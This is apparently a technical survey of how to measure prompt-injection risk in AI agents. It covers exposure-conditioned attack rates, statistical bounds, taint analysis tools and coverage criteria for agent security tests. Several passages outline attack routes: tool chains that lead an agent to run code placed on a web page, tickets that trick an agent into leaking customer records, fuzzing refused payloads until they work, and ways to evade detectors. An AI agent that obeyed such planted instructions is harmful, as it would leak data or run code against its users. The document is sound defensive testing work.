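Leaving out tasks in which the agent misses the payload could bias the attack success rate (ASR) in either direction. Jin and colleagues compared the ASR on all tasks with the ASR on tasks that the agent fails even without an attack. These are not exactly the tasks in which it misses the payload, but the two groups probably overlap. With MobileProbe's own payloads, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an ASR of 85.1% overall and 90.3% on the tasks it fails. With payloads from an older method that the researchers adapted for phones, the rates were 40.6% and 15.9%.

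Medical researchers face a similar choice when patients do not follow the treatment they were assigned. Ferreira and Tanni (2026), in *Why intention-to-treat matters*, describe a trial of two kinds of breathing support where 117 of 1,766 patients switched from one to the other. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps every patient in their assigned group and estimates the effect of prescribing a treatment. A per-protocol analysis includes only patients who followed the plan. Many patients switch because they are getting worse, so those who remain tend to be healthier, and the treatment can look better than it is. Ferreira and Tanni recommend intention-to-treat as the main analysis, with per-protocol as a check.

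The ASR over all trials resembles an intention-to-treat analysis in a clinical trial, and the exposure-conditioned ASR resembles a per-protocol analysis. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, warns that exclusions are particularly likely to cause bias when their frequency and reasons differ between groups. In *MobileWorldSafety*, exclusions remove 8% of Gemini-3-Pro's trials and 37% of MAI-UI-8B's. Agent testers still can't rely only on the ASR over all trials, because an attacker can work to get a payload in front of the agent. They also need to know how the agent behaves after exposure, even if that estimate is less reliable.

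### Worst-case bounds

A tester can calculate how much the missing trials could matter without assuming anything about them. Suppose an agent had n trials, with s successful attacks and m trials in which the payload never arrived. If every payload had arrived, the attacker would have had at least s successes and at most s + m, so

s/n ≤ ASR with full exposure ≤ (s + m)/n

The width of this range is m/n, the share of trials with missing exposure. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces the approach to work by the economist Charles Manski in 1989 and considers it a logical starting point for research with missing data. For the six agents, the ranges are:

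| Agent | Missed payloads | ASR, exposed trials | ASR, all trials | Range with full exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 12 | 66.9% | 61.3% | 61.3–69.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18 | 51.6% | 45.1% | 45.1–57.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 24 | 49.2% | 40.8% | 40.8–57.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 47.5% | 40.1% | 40.1–55.6% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 36 | 44.3% | 33.1% | 33.1–58.5% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 53 | 40.4% | 25.4% | 25.4–62.7% |

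The ranges for Gemini-3-Pro and MAI-UI-8B overlap, so these data do not settle which is more vulnerable. But their order would reverse only if MAI-UI-8B had obeyed at least 52 of the 53 payloads it never saw and Gemini-3-Pro at most one of its 12, which seems very unlikely. Gemini-3-Pro's range lies entirely above those of the other four agents, so it would rank as more vulnerable than them whatever the results of the missing trials.

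The claim that MAI-UI-8B is the least vulnerable is much weaker. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have obeyed the payloads it missed at the same rate as the ones it read. MAI-UI-8B would then have the same attack rate if it obeyed about 31 of the 53 payloads it missed, which is quite possible. MAI-UI-8B's upper limit would also rise above 62.7% if some of its defended runs were vacuous.

A common complaint about the method is that it produces ranges this wide. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds for surveys in 1953 and abandoned them because they were often too conservative. The usual alternative is to assume that the missing trials would have gone like the others. This gives a single figure of 40.4% for MAI-UI-8B, but only by assuming there is no selection problem. A more useful compromise is to report how many of the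 missed attacks would have to succeed to change the conclusion.

Adding more tasks does not narrow the range. If MAI-UI-8B kept missing 37% of payloads, the range would still be 37 points wide after 1,420 tasks. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) treats this kind of uncertainty as separate from that caused by a small sample. A tester can narrow the range by getting more payloads to the agent, for instance with direct placement.

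### What zero successes can establish

Small samples limit what a tester can conclude even when every payload arrives. The usual 95% confidence interval for a rate p over n trials is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With no successes p is zero, so the interval has no width, as if the tester had proved that attacks never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula also performs badly at other rates in small samples, and they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The upper Wilson limit is

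(p + z²/2n + z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0, the square root becomes z/2n, the top line adds up to z²/n, and the whole expression simplifies to

z² / (n + z²)

| Exposed trials, no successes | Upper 95% limit on the ASR |
|---|---|
| 4 | 49% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 43 | 8.2% |
| 73 | 5.0% |
| 381 | 1.0% |

Here n must be the number of exposed trials. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, only four of 43 payloads were delivered, so finding no successful attacks would have been compatible with an agent that obeys nearly half of the payloads it reads. In the corrected harness, llama3.1:8b ran the tool that returned the payload in 41 attacks, which gives a limit of 8.6%. An agent that reaches the payload as rarely as MAI-UI-8B would need about 610 trials to get the 381 exposures required for a limit of 1%.

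The choice of method also matters when there are very few trials. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues consider too wide in practice, has an upper limit of 60% for four trials, but four trials are too few to be informative with either method.

### Repeated runs of one task

Testers often run each task several times because agents behave partly at random. Repeats give a better estimate for each task, but they don't add as much information as new tasks.

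The results of Liao and colleagues show how large the difference can be. For the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a single run had an ASR of about 32.3%. If the three runs of each task had been independent, at least one would have succeeded in 1 − (1 − 0.323)³ = 69% of tasks. The real figure was 42.9%, because the same tasks tended to fall every time. Statisticians express this agreement as a correlation ρ, and k runs of a task are worth about

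k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent runs. The shares of tasks that fell at least once, at least twice and all three times imply a ρ of about 0.68, so three runs were worth about 1.3.

In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) planted a payload in the introductory file of 100 code repositories and reported three rates, each with a Wilson interval. In the repositories with the simplest structure, the agent opened the file in 92.1% of sessions and obeyed the payload in 47.6% of those, for an ASR of 44.0%. In the most modular repositories, the figures were 86.0%, 30.6% and 26.5%. This reporting is unusually good because the separate rates show that most of the drop in ASR came after exposure. But the 1,261 sessions came from only 100 repositories, and some other experiments used 1,000 sessions from ten, so intervals that treat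 the sessions as independent are probably too narrow.

A common remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole tasks at random, with all their runs, and recalculates the rate. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models play strategic games, this made the intervals for individual models a median of 4.1 times wider than Wilson intervals. The bootstrap doesn't help when there are no successes, because every new sample also contains none. The cautious choice is then to set n to the number of exposed tasks. Ten runs of each of 43 tasks without a success would give an upper limit of 0.9% if all 430 runs were independent, but 8.2% if runs of the same task always agreed.

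Repeated runs also complicate the exposure-conditioned rate, because pooling them gives more weight to tasks whose payload the agent reaches more often. Suppose an agent reaches one payload in all ten runs and obeys it once, and reaches another in only two runs and obeys it both times. Pooling the runs gives 3/12, or 25%, while averaging the two tasks' rates gives 55%.

Liao and colleagues count an attack as successful if it works in any of three runs, which is reasonable for an attacker who can try three times. But an agent that reached the payload in only one of the three runs faced only one attempt. If it obeys one payload in five, its chance of failing is 20%, compared with 49% for an equally susceptible agent that saw the payload in all three runs. A tester should either compare tasks with the same number of exposed runs or report the rate for single runs.

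### Comparing agents on the tasks they share

Two agents can be compared fairly on the tasks in which both received the payload. Medical statisticians use the same idea when some patients die before an outcome such as quality of life can be measured. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains that the survivors of two treatments may be different kinds of patients, so the effect is well defined only for patients who would survive under either treatment. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) notes that nobody can observe who these patients are, because each patient receives only one treatment. Agent testers, by contrast, can see which tasks delivered the payload to both agents, because every agent can attempt every task.

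In *MobileWorldSafety*, Gemini-3-Pro was exposed to the attack in 130 of the 142 tasks and MAI-UI-8B in 89, so both were exposed in at least 130 + 89 − 142 = 77 tasks and at most 89. Gemini-3-Pro avoided harm in only 43 of its exposed trials. If the two agents shared 80 exposed tasks, it must have failed at least 37 of them, while MAI-UI-8B failed only 36 in the whole benchmark. Gemini-3-Pro must therefore have been more vulnerable on the shared tasks if there were at least 80. There were at least 80 if MAI-UI-8B, which missed the payload in 53 tasks, also missed it in three or more of the 12 where Gemini-3-Pro did. Chance alone would produce an overlap of four or five, and tasks that are hard to navigate probably defeat both agents, which would increase the overlap.

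Results on shared tasks are weak evidence about the tasks that only one agent can reach. The set of shared tasks also shrinks with every weak agent added to the comparison, so it is better to compare agents in pairs. For each pair, the tester should report the number of shared tasks, the number on which only the first agent failed, and the number on which only the second failed.

### What to report

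Some reports collect the data needed to separate failed attacks from attacks the agent never saw, but then merge the two categories. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 runs, and its outcome table has a single row for "Failure / not reached", which contains 92.4% of runs under one of its two judges. According to the text, the agent explicitly refused in 68.4% of all runs, and hostile content reached the model without a recorded success in another 21.6%. If the refusals followed exposure, at most about 2% of runs missed the payload, and the result is much more informative than it appears in the table.

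A minimum report needs only a few counts and the rates that follow from them. For *MobileWorldSafety*, with Wilson intervals in brackets, it would look like this:

| What to report | Gemini-3-Pro | MAI-UI-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, and runs per task | 142, one each | 142, one each |
| Evidence of exposure | Final state and AI judge | Final state and AI judge |
| Exposed trials | 130 | 89 |
| Trials with no exposure, or unclear | 12 | 53 |
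| Attacks completed | 76 | 29 |
| Attacks begun but not completed | 11 | 7 |
| ASR, all trials | 61.3% (53.1–68.9%) | 25.4% (18.9–33.1%) |
| Exposure-conditioned ASR | 66.9% (58.5–74.4%) | 40.4% (30.9–50.8%) |
| Worst-case range with full exposure | 61.3–69.7% | 25.4–62.7% |

Both rates count attacks that the agent began but did not complete, as Chen and colleagues do. If a test includes a defence that removes payloads, the report also needs a row for the trials in which the defence removed one.

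## Static and taint analysis: listing the paths an attack could take

An attack success rate describes only the attacks that a tester chose to run. A tester can deliver two hundred payloads to the agent and still miss most of the ways an outsider could do harm. To find these gaps, the tester needs a list of what the tests should cover. Static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, can produce this list by finding the sources and sinks and tracing how data could get from a source to a sink.

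### Six pairs, one of them tested

Suppose an agent reads web pages, an inbox and support tickets, and can send mail and run shell commands. Outsiders can write to all three inputs, which makes them sources, and both actions are sinks. Any source might lead to either sink, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 source–sink pairs. A team now sends the agent 200 attacks by email, all of which try to make it send mail:

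| Source | Sink: sending mail | Sink: running a shell command |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0 attacks | 0 attacks |
| Inbox | 200 attacks | 0 attacks |
| Support tickets | 0 attacks | 0 attacks |

The team has covered one pair in six, and another 200 attacks of the same kind would not change that. If every payload arrived and none succeeded, the Wilson formula gives an upper 95% limit of 1.9% on the attack success rate for the tested pair, but the other five pairs have no limit. Spreading the same 200 attacks evenly would give about 33 per pair and an upper limit of roughly 10% for each. Covering every pair is usually worth the looser limit, especially when one of the untested sinks can run any command on the machine.

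A trial should count towards a source-sink pair only if the payload reached the model from that source and the agent could have used that sink.

One pair can also have several routes. If the agent can save notes and read them later, the text of a ticket can influence a shell command either directly or through a note. With two routes for each pair, there are 12 routes to test.

### Definitions and uses

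Software testers have faced the same choice between covering pairs and covering routes. *A Survey on Data-Flow Testing* traces data-flow testing to a 1976 paper by Herman. Rapps and Weyuker later defined a family of criteria for it in *Selecting Software Test Data Using Data Flow Information* (1985). They argued that a tester has little reason to trust a computation if no test has used its result, even when the tests have run every line.

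A definition is a place where a program gives a variable a value, and a use is a place where the program reads that value. For example, an online shop's program might set postage to £5, change it to zero if the order is £50 or more, and then add postage to the price. Postage has two definitions and one use, which makes two definition–use pairs. An £80 order runs every line but covers only one pair, because the zero overwrites the £5 before the program adds it. An order under £50 covers the other pair.

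Rapps and Weyuker also distinguish two kinds of use. In a computation use, the value goes into a calculation or an output, as postage does here. In a predicate use, the value determines which branch the program takes, as the price does when the program compares it with £50.

Three of their criteria carry over to the agent with six pairs, if a source stands for a definition and a sink for a use:

- All-defs requires each definition to reach at least one use. Three kinds of attack would be enough, one from each source.
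- All-uses requires each definition to reach every use it can. This takes all six pairs.
- All-du-paths requires every route between a definition and a use, apart from repeated loops. This takes all 12 routes.

Their main example is a square-root program with two lines in the wrong order. Tests can cover every branch and still miss the error, because the program may stop before it uses the wrong value. Tests that satisfy all-defs must use that value, so they should reveal the error.

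### Following tainted data

Taint analysis applies the same tracing to security. It labels data from a source as tainted, passes the label to everything the program computes from that data, and reports when labelled data reaches a sink. A static version uses the code to trace flows that could occur in runs that have not happened, while a dynamic version follows the labels during a real run.

An analysis must find the sinks and also check whether the agent's input can affect what they do. *Beyond Predefined Sinks (2026)* compares three agent tools that contain the same operation for running a command. In two of them, the agent's input can affect the command. In the third, the code first replaces the input with a fixed value, so the agent cannot influence what runs. A search that looks only for dangerous operations would flag all three.

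Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, describe a scanner that developers run on an agent's Python code and settings before deployment. The software sends each file to one or more of four scanners. One looks for passwords and keys left in files, one for excessive privileges, and one for risky settings in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. The fourth traces data through Python code in four stages:

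1. It marks function inputs, replies from the model and incoming web requests as tainted.
2. It builds a graph of how values move between variables.
3. It looks for code that makes a value safer, such as a function that quotes text for the shell.
4. It searches the graph for a route from a tainted value to a dangerous operation, such as running a command or a database query.

A rule engine then merges duplicate findings and gives each one a confidence score. A finding inside a tool function starts at 0.90, because the model may write the tool's inputs, and one in ordinary code starts at 0.55. If the scanner found a safety check, the engine multiplies the score by 0.20. With a check, a finding about a tool that passes its input to the shell would drop from 0.90 to 0.18, and the software hides findings below 0.30. Simple type checks count as safety checks, although confirming that a command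 is text does not make it harmless. Anyone using the scanner to build a coverage list should read the hidden findings too.

Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 known faults in 22 code samples and raised six false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11. Zhang and colleagues built this benchmark themselves, and 22 of its faults are exposed credentials or bad MCP settings, which a scanner can find without tracing data flow. The more relevant result is that Agent Audit found all 19 injection and code execution faults.

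Even with a perfect score there, the scanner would identify only the sink in each source–sink pair. It can show that the model's output may become a shell command, but not whether the model could have read a support ticket first. It also follows data only within a single function, so it can miss a tool that passes its input to a helper function that runs the command.

### Joining tools into chains

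*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) traces data from one tool to the next, working backwards from the sinks. The study covered 20 popular open-source agent programs with 998 tools between them.

The ChainFuzzer software first searches each tool's code for five kinds of dangerous operation: running shell commands, executing program code, making web requests, rendering page templates and querying databases. It keeps a tool as a sink only if the tool's inputs can affect the operation. This left 199 tools. It then looks for other tools that could pass data to each sink. Two tools have a direct link if an output of one fits an input of the other, as when a search returns a web address and a downloader takes one. They have an indirect link if one can save something that the other later reads or runs.

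These rules also connect tools that nobody would use together, so a language model discarded the chains that didn't make sense as a task, leaving 2,388 candidates. In a typical chain, the agent searches the web for a software patch, downloads it, saves it to a file and runs the file. Each step is reasonable, but together they can make the agent run code that a stranger put on a web page.

Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the chains by hand and found that 183 were correct in every link. Most listed chains therefore exist, but this check doesn't show how many real chains the list lacks. False chains waste some effort, but missing chains are a bigger problem for measuring coverage because they never show up as untested, which makes coverage look better than it is.

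The language model could cause such omissions, because a chain that makes little sense as an ordinary task may still be useful to an attacker. *ACaM (2026)*, another analyser for agents, limits this risk by using only static analysis for tracing. A language model makes only the remaining judgements and cannot weaken what static analysis has established. Gaps in the catalogue of dangerous operations can also cause omissions. ChainFuzzer's catalogue has no category for sending mail, so three of the six pairs in the example could be missing from its list.

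An agent may also never follow a chain on the list. ChainFuzzer therefore writes a request that leads the agent through the tools in order, runs it and records the trace. If the agent strays, a language model compares the trace with the intended chain and looks for the cause, such as a missing file or a skipped step. It then edits the relevant part of the request and tries again. ChainFuzzer accepts a request as stable once the agent has followed the whole chain five times in a row. In the sample of 200 chains, the agent completed the chain in 27% of runs with the first drafts and 95% with the repaired requests. ChainFuzzer produced stable requests for 2,213 of the 2,388 chains (93%).

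ChainFuzzer then planted payloads along these chains and used a fuzzing loop to vary any that the model refused. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 programs, and 302 of them needed more than one tool. Without the step that repairs requests, it found only 96.

In 225 of the 365 cases, the attack came from the user. The other 140 were indirect prompt injections, which came through outside content such as a web page. An attack by the user is a real danger to a company that runs the agent on its own servers, but much less of one to someone running an agent on a personal laptop. The requests also spell out the steps for the agent, so the results show that a chain can carry an attack, but not how often an ordinary request would lead an agent to follow it.

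### What the model does to the labels

Static and taint analysis can trace data between tools because tools are ordinary code. Between tool calls, however, the data passes through the model, and no code describes what the model does with it.

In the shop program, the £5 had no further effect once the zero overwrote it. Text in an agent's input, however, usually stays there, and the model can draw on all of it at every later step. If the agent reads a support ticket at step 3 of a 20-step run, a strict tracker has to mark the remaining 17 steps as tainted, including a reply that the user dictated word for word. Such a tracker misses nothing while the labels last, but its warnings soon carry little information.

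A tracker that follows only copied text can miss leaks. It catches a message sent to an address that appeared in the ticket. But suppose an attacker writes in the ticket that company policy now requires all customer records to go to the sales list, and the agent already has that list's address. The ticket causes the leak, but the tracker can miss it because the message need not contain any of the ticket's text.

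In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often the strict rule of treating everything as tainted is wrong. They collected language model calls from open-source programs, filled in realistic inputs, and had three other models judge which inputs the output reflected. Between 12% and 14% of inputs had no visible effect, so the rule was right about seven times in eight for a single call. It probably does worse for agents, whose long histories contain more text unrelated to the current step.

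Sightline tries to remove the unnecessary labels by reading the model's attention, the internal weights that set how much the model draws on each earlier word. Xu and colleagues prove that, for small changes, a piece of text can influence the output only through attention. But a model can attend heavily to text without using it, and faint attention does not rule out influence, so no simple cut-off works. They therefore trained the tool on labelled examples and set it to miss about 1% of true flows. At that setting, it removed between 44% and 66% of the false flows, depending on the model.

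This is much better than marking everything, but the 1% is an average over calls similar to those used for calibration. An attacker can search for wording that falls within the 1%.

### Tracing influence after the run

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, define the flow of information by its influence on the agent, whether or not any text survives. They distinguish three kinds:

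- Explicit flow: content from the source appears in the sink call, possibly in other words.
- Implicit flow: the source changes which action the agent takes, but none of its content appears there.
- Asynchronous flow: the agent stores the content in memory, and it affects an action in a later session.

The first two correspond fairly closely to computation and predicate uses. Their tool, NeuroTaint, works on the trace of a finished run. For each sink call, it searches for content from earlier sources, first by exact match and then by similarity of meaning. It also saves the labels with anything the agent stores, so that it can use them in later sessions. If it finds no match, it uses a language model to compare two versions of the history, one with neutral text in place of the source, and predict whether the agent would still have made the call. Running the agent again without the source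 would give stronger evidence than this prediction, but it would cost more and need several runs.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, half of them with a flow from source to sink. They compared it with FIDES, an earlier system that relies on labels and known paths between tools:

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
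| Share of alarms that were correct | 92.1% | 50.5% |

The comparison somewhat favors NeuroTaint, because FIDES is designed to block risky actions in advance and to treat any path as suspicious. NeuroTaint's false alarms are also concentrated in scenarios where the agent's output merely shares a topic with the source. The benchmark has 14 of these, and NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all of them. An assistant that reads and writes mail about the same project would produce this kind of overlap constantly. If half of the 200 scenarios without a flow were of this type, only about 65% of the alarms would be correct.

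The share of flows found reflects both the detector's errors and the agent's resistance, because a scenario counts as having a flow if its design calls for one, even if the agent ignores the hostile text. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced the small model that drove the agents in the main test, the share fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model stopped some attacks before they reached a sink, which would have left nothing to detect in those runs.

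Repeated payloads could also defeat NeuroTaint's check for implicit flow, which replaces sources one at a time. If two emails contain the same instruction, either may be enough to cause the action, so replacing only one may change nothing. Xu and colleagues found this weakness in a simple method that removes one input from a single model call. When they added two more copies of the content, the method's score fell from 93–97 to 54–69 (50 is chance and 100 is perfect). AgentDojo's standard attack often plants several copies, so a tester who uses it should replace them all together.

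### Using the list

The team with six pairs can see that five are untested, and each untested pair gives a source and a sink for the next attack to use. Some pairs may be impossible, for example because the harness turns off the shell while the agent handles tickets. Rapps and Weyuker noted that no program can decide in general whether a path can ever run, so a tool will always list some pairs that no test can exercise. The team should record why it excluded a pair and recheck the reason whenever the harness changes.

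A source-sink pair that passes one test may still be unsafe, because a payload with different wording may succeed. A flow from source to sink also isn't necessarily a fault. A user who asks the agent to email a summary of their inbox wants the inbox to affect the outgoing message, and static analysis alone can't distinguish that from a leak.

Static analysis comes closest to showing safety when it finds no path, as when the agent that reads tickets has no shell tool and shares no files or memory with an agent that has one. That conclusion depends on the list of paths being complete. *When Agents Do Not Stop (2026)* describes several other analysers for agents, which look for problems such as privacy leaks and missing sandboxes. Two of these tools could produce quite different lists for the same agent, so a path may be missing from one list because that tool doesn't look for it.

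## Coverage criteria for agents and what they show

A coverage criterion lists the items a test set must exercise, and coverage is the fraction it exercises. A list of source–sink pairs is one such criterion. In 2026 researchers proposed several others for agents. The items differ widely among these criteria, and a test set with no attacks can fully satisfy some of them.

### Lines, branches and mutants

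The older criteria come from ordinary software. In the earlier online shop example, postage is free on orders of £50 or more. Statement coverage is the share of the program's lines that the tests run. An £80 order runs every line, so its statement coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests produce. The £80 order produces only one of the two outcomes, so its branch coverage is 50%. Adding a £30 order raises this to 100%.

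Mutation testing makes small changes to the program and checks whether a test that used to pass now fails. Each changed program is a mutant, and a test that fails on it has killed it. The mutation score is

killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

where an equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so that no test could kill it. Suppose a mutant changes "£50 or more" to "more than £50". The £80 and £30 orders both still come out right, and the mutant survives despite full branch coverage.

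### How much of the harness developers test

An agent's harness is ordinary code, so all three criteria apply to it directly. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured them in ten popular open-source agent programs, including OpenHands, OpenClaw and Aider. They focused mainly on code whose behaviour depends on what the model writes, such as the code that reads a tool call and decides whether to run it. To find this code, they traced data through each program, as in taint analysis, with the model's replies as the source. This code made up an average of 22% of the lines and 32% of the branches.

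The developers' own tests ran 44% of these lines and 41% of the branches, and the average mutation score was 34%. About 38% of the mutants were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that the tests ran but caused no test to fail, so more than four in ten of the mutants that the tests reached survived.

Xiong and colleagues also drew a random sample of 700 branch conditions from this code and sorted them by purpose. They called a condition fully covered if the tests had produced all its outcomes. That was true of 26% of the sample, while the tests had never reached 50% of it. Some purposes fared much worse than others:

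| What the condition handles | Fully covered |
|---|---|
| Tool actions | 38.18% (63 of 165) |
| Feedback from the environment | 18.39% (16 of 87) |
| Error recovery | 17.65% (9 of 51) |
| Orchestration (control of the agent's workflow) | 14.29% (14 of 98) |

A likely reason, according to Xiong and colleagues, is that tool calls follow a fixed format, so a developer can easily write valid ones and vary them. Orchestration is harder to set up in a test because it depends on what has already happened in the run.

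The most relevant conditions for injection attacks are probably the policy guards, which can block a model-generated action. Tests fully covered 15 of the 30 guards in the sample, the best result for any kind of decision. Each of the other 15 had at least one outcome that no test produced. If the missing outcome is blocking the action, the tests haven't checked that the guard can do so.

These are developers' tests of their own code, and they usually replace the model with a mock that returns prepared replies. High coverage therefore does not show whether the real model would obey hostile text. A mock is still useful for testing a guard, because it can issue the harmful tool call without the developer having to wait for an attack to get past the model. Kimi Code, a coding agent with 93% line coverage in its model-dependent code, has reusable helpers for building mock replies.

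### Counting tools, paths and models

Most of what an injection test is about happens outside the harness code, in what the model reads and which tools it then calls. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, defines five kinds of coverage for this, all computed from traces:

| Kind of coverage | Formula |
|---|---|
| Tool | Tools used / tools available |
| Path | Different sequences of actions seen / estimated number of possible sequences |
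| State | 1 − e^(−k/λ), for k distinct simplified states seen and a constant λ set for the type of agent |
| Boundary | Extreme tool inputs tried / extreme tool inputs listed |
| Model | Models tested / models the agent is meant to support |

If an agent has ten tools and the tests use three of them, tool coverage is 0.30. This shows that seven tools went unused, but almost nothing about how well the other three were tested, because a tool called once with a trivial input counts as much as one called with many different inputs, as Bhardwaj points out.

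Suppose that in one test set, the agent has to look up a colleague, check the calendar and email a lunch invitation. Another test set contains 200 hostile emails, each designed to make the agent look up a customer, read the calendar and email the details to a stranger. Both use the same three tools and have a tool coverage of 0.30. The first team could raise its coverage to 1.00 by adding one harmless task for each remaining tool, without ever exposing its agent to an attack payload.

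Path coverage has a different weakness, because nobody knows how many paths an agent could take. Bhardwaj suggests borrowing a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen:

estimated paths = d + f₁² / 2f₂

Here d is the number of different paths seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. With 20 paths, ten of them seen once and five seen twice, the estimate is 20 + 100/10 = 30 and coverage is 20/30, or 67%. If the next run takes a new path, the estimate rises to 21 + 121/10 = 33.1 and coverage falls to 63%, although the tests have explored more. Bhardwaj acknowledges this and shows that the effect fades as the number of paths grows. A team that checks coverage after every run should still expect it to fall sometimes when a run finds a new path.

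The overall score is the geometric mean of the five figures, so it is zero if any of them is zero. A figure that is low but above zero reduces the score less severely. For example, tests that cover only 30% of the tools but get full marks on the other four figures still score 0.30^(1/5) = 0.79 overall.

*AgentAssay* also has a mutation score for agents. The mutants are changes to the prompt, tools, model or context, such as a dropped instruction or a missing tool. Because an agent's answers vary from run to run, a mutant counts as killed only if it causes a statistically significant difference, either in the verdicts and pass rates or in the outputs generally. The second option is lenient because swapping models will usually change the outputs measurably. A test set could therefore kill that mutant without checking anything related to safety.

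### Counting permissions

Some systems consist of several agents, each with its own tools, that pass work to one another. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, draw such a system as a graph and count four kinds of item: the agents that a request can reach, the tools each agent may use, the tools each agent may not use, and the routes by which one agent can hand work to another. For each kind, coverage is

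items for which some test produced the required evidence / all items of that kind

The running example is an airline's customer service system. It has two tools and three agents (one that sorts requests, one that answers questions and one that books seats). That gives 13 items to cover: the three agents, two allowed agent–tool pairs, four forbidden pairs and four routes.

The forbidden pairs matter most for security, and the definition handles them carefully. A run in which the question-answering agent never changed a seat doesn't cover the rule that it must not change seats. The trace has to contain explicit evidence that the rule came into play, such as a refusal, a block or an attempted call. This excludes the simplest kind of vacuous pass. (A system with no forbidden pairs, however, gets a coverage of 100% on them by convention, which a report should mark as "none" instead.)

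A language model wrote a user request for each item, ran it, and revised it up to five times if the trace didn't show the required evidence. Across ten small systems, the requests covered 45 of 65 allowed pairs and 31 of 41 routes. The paper's abstract gives larger totals, 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, which don't match the results by system. Most of the uncovered pairs and routes involved tools and agents that a request could reach only through several handovers, or agents whose jobs overlapped.

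The experiment measured forbidden pairs more narrowly than the definition, counting only attempted calls, which it found for 23 of 248 pairs. The other 225 could include agents that considered the forbidden tool and didn't call it, and agents that never received a request that might prompt the call. In the airline system, requests to change a seat tended to go straight to the booking agent, which is allowed to change seats. Where that happened, the question-answering agent never had the choice, so the zero violations for that pair are closer to an invalid test than to a pass.

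The 248 forbidden pairs apparently include every agent-tool pair that the developer had not allowed, because in each of the ten systems the number of forbidden pairs equals the number of agents times the number of tools, minus the allowed pairs. Large systems therefore dominate the total. A single system with 12 agents and 12 tools supplies 132 of the 248 pairs, and without it the share of pairs with a violation rises from 9.3% to 14.7% (17 of 116).

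### Counting a rule only when its condition arises

The closest match to exposure comes from work on agent skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. Tan, Huang and Sun (2026), in *Skill Coverage*, rewrite each instruction in the form "When [condition], the agent shall [behaviour]". In one of their examples, the condition is that the agent puts calculated values into a spreadsheet, and the required behaviour is to work them out with Excel formulas. A run then gets one of three labels for this rule:

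- Not covered: the agent never added calculated values to a spreadsheet.
- Pass: it added them and used formulas.
- Fail: it added them but worked them out some other way.

Coverage is the number of passes and failures divided by the total number of labels. A failure counts as covered because the test exercised the rule.

A security rule fits the same form. In the rule "When a file contains instructions from an outsider, the agent shall not follow them", the condition is exposure to those instructions. "Not covered" then means the trial is void because the agent was not exposed, "pass" means the agent resisted, and "fail" means it obeyed.

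Deciding whether the condition arose is the hard part, and Tan and colleagues tested how reliably people and a language model can do it. Their rules came from 202 skills and gave 5,298 cases, counting each rule once for every task that uses it. Two people independently labelled a sample of 359 cases. In 352 of them (98.05%), they agreed on whether the rule was covered. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model that would label the remaining cases, agreed with the human labels in 318 (88.58%). Agreement fell to 81.89% when the model also had to distinguish passes from failures.

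Tan and colleagues then applied the method to SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 tasks that come with skills. Five combinations of agent and model covered between 38.66% and 45.51% of the rules in an average run through the tasks. Agents that completed more tasks did not cover more rules. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 53% of the tasks and had the lowest coverage, while OpenHands with DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 33% of the tasks and covered 43.73% of the rules.

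The ranking of the five is doubtful, because the highest and lowest coverage are only seven points apart and the judge disagreed with the human labels in 11% of the checked cases. Those cases all came from one combination, Codex with GPT-5.5, and the judge could make different errors on other agents' traces. The main finding is safer, because even if every disagreement were a covered rule that the judge had missed, over 40% of the rules would still have gone untested in an average run.

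An injection test needs this kind of judgement less often, because a search for the payload's text can settle most cases.

### A criterion for injection tests

These ideas combine into a criterion for injection tests. An item is a source–sink pair together with a type of attack, and it counts as covered only if at least one trial has recorded exposure to that type of attack from that source while the agent could use that sink. If I is the set of possible items and eᵢ is the number of such trials for item i, then

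coverage = (number of items in I with eᵢ ≥ 1) / (number of items in I)

Take again the agent with six source–sink pairs. Its team uses two types of attack, a plain order and a request disguised as part of a procedure, which makes 12 items. The harness turns off the shell while the agent handles tickets, so two items are impossible and ten remain. The table gives the number of trials with recorded exposure, out of all trials for that item:

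| Source and sink | Plain order | Disguised as a procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, sending mail | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Web pages, running a command | 17 of 20 | No trials |
| Inbox, sending mail | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Inbox, running a command | 20 of 20 | No trials |
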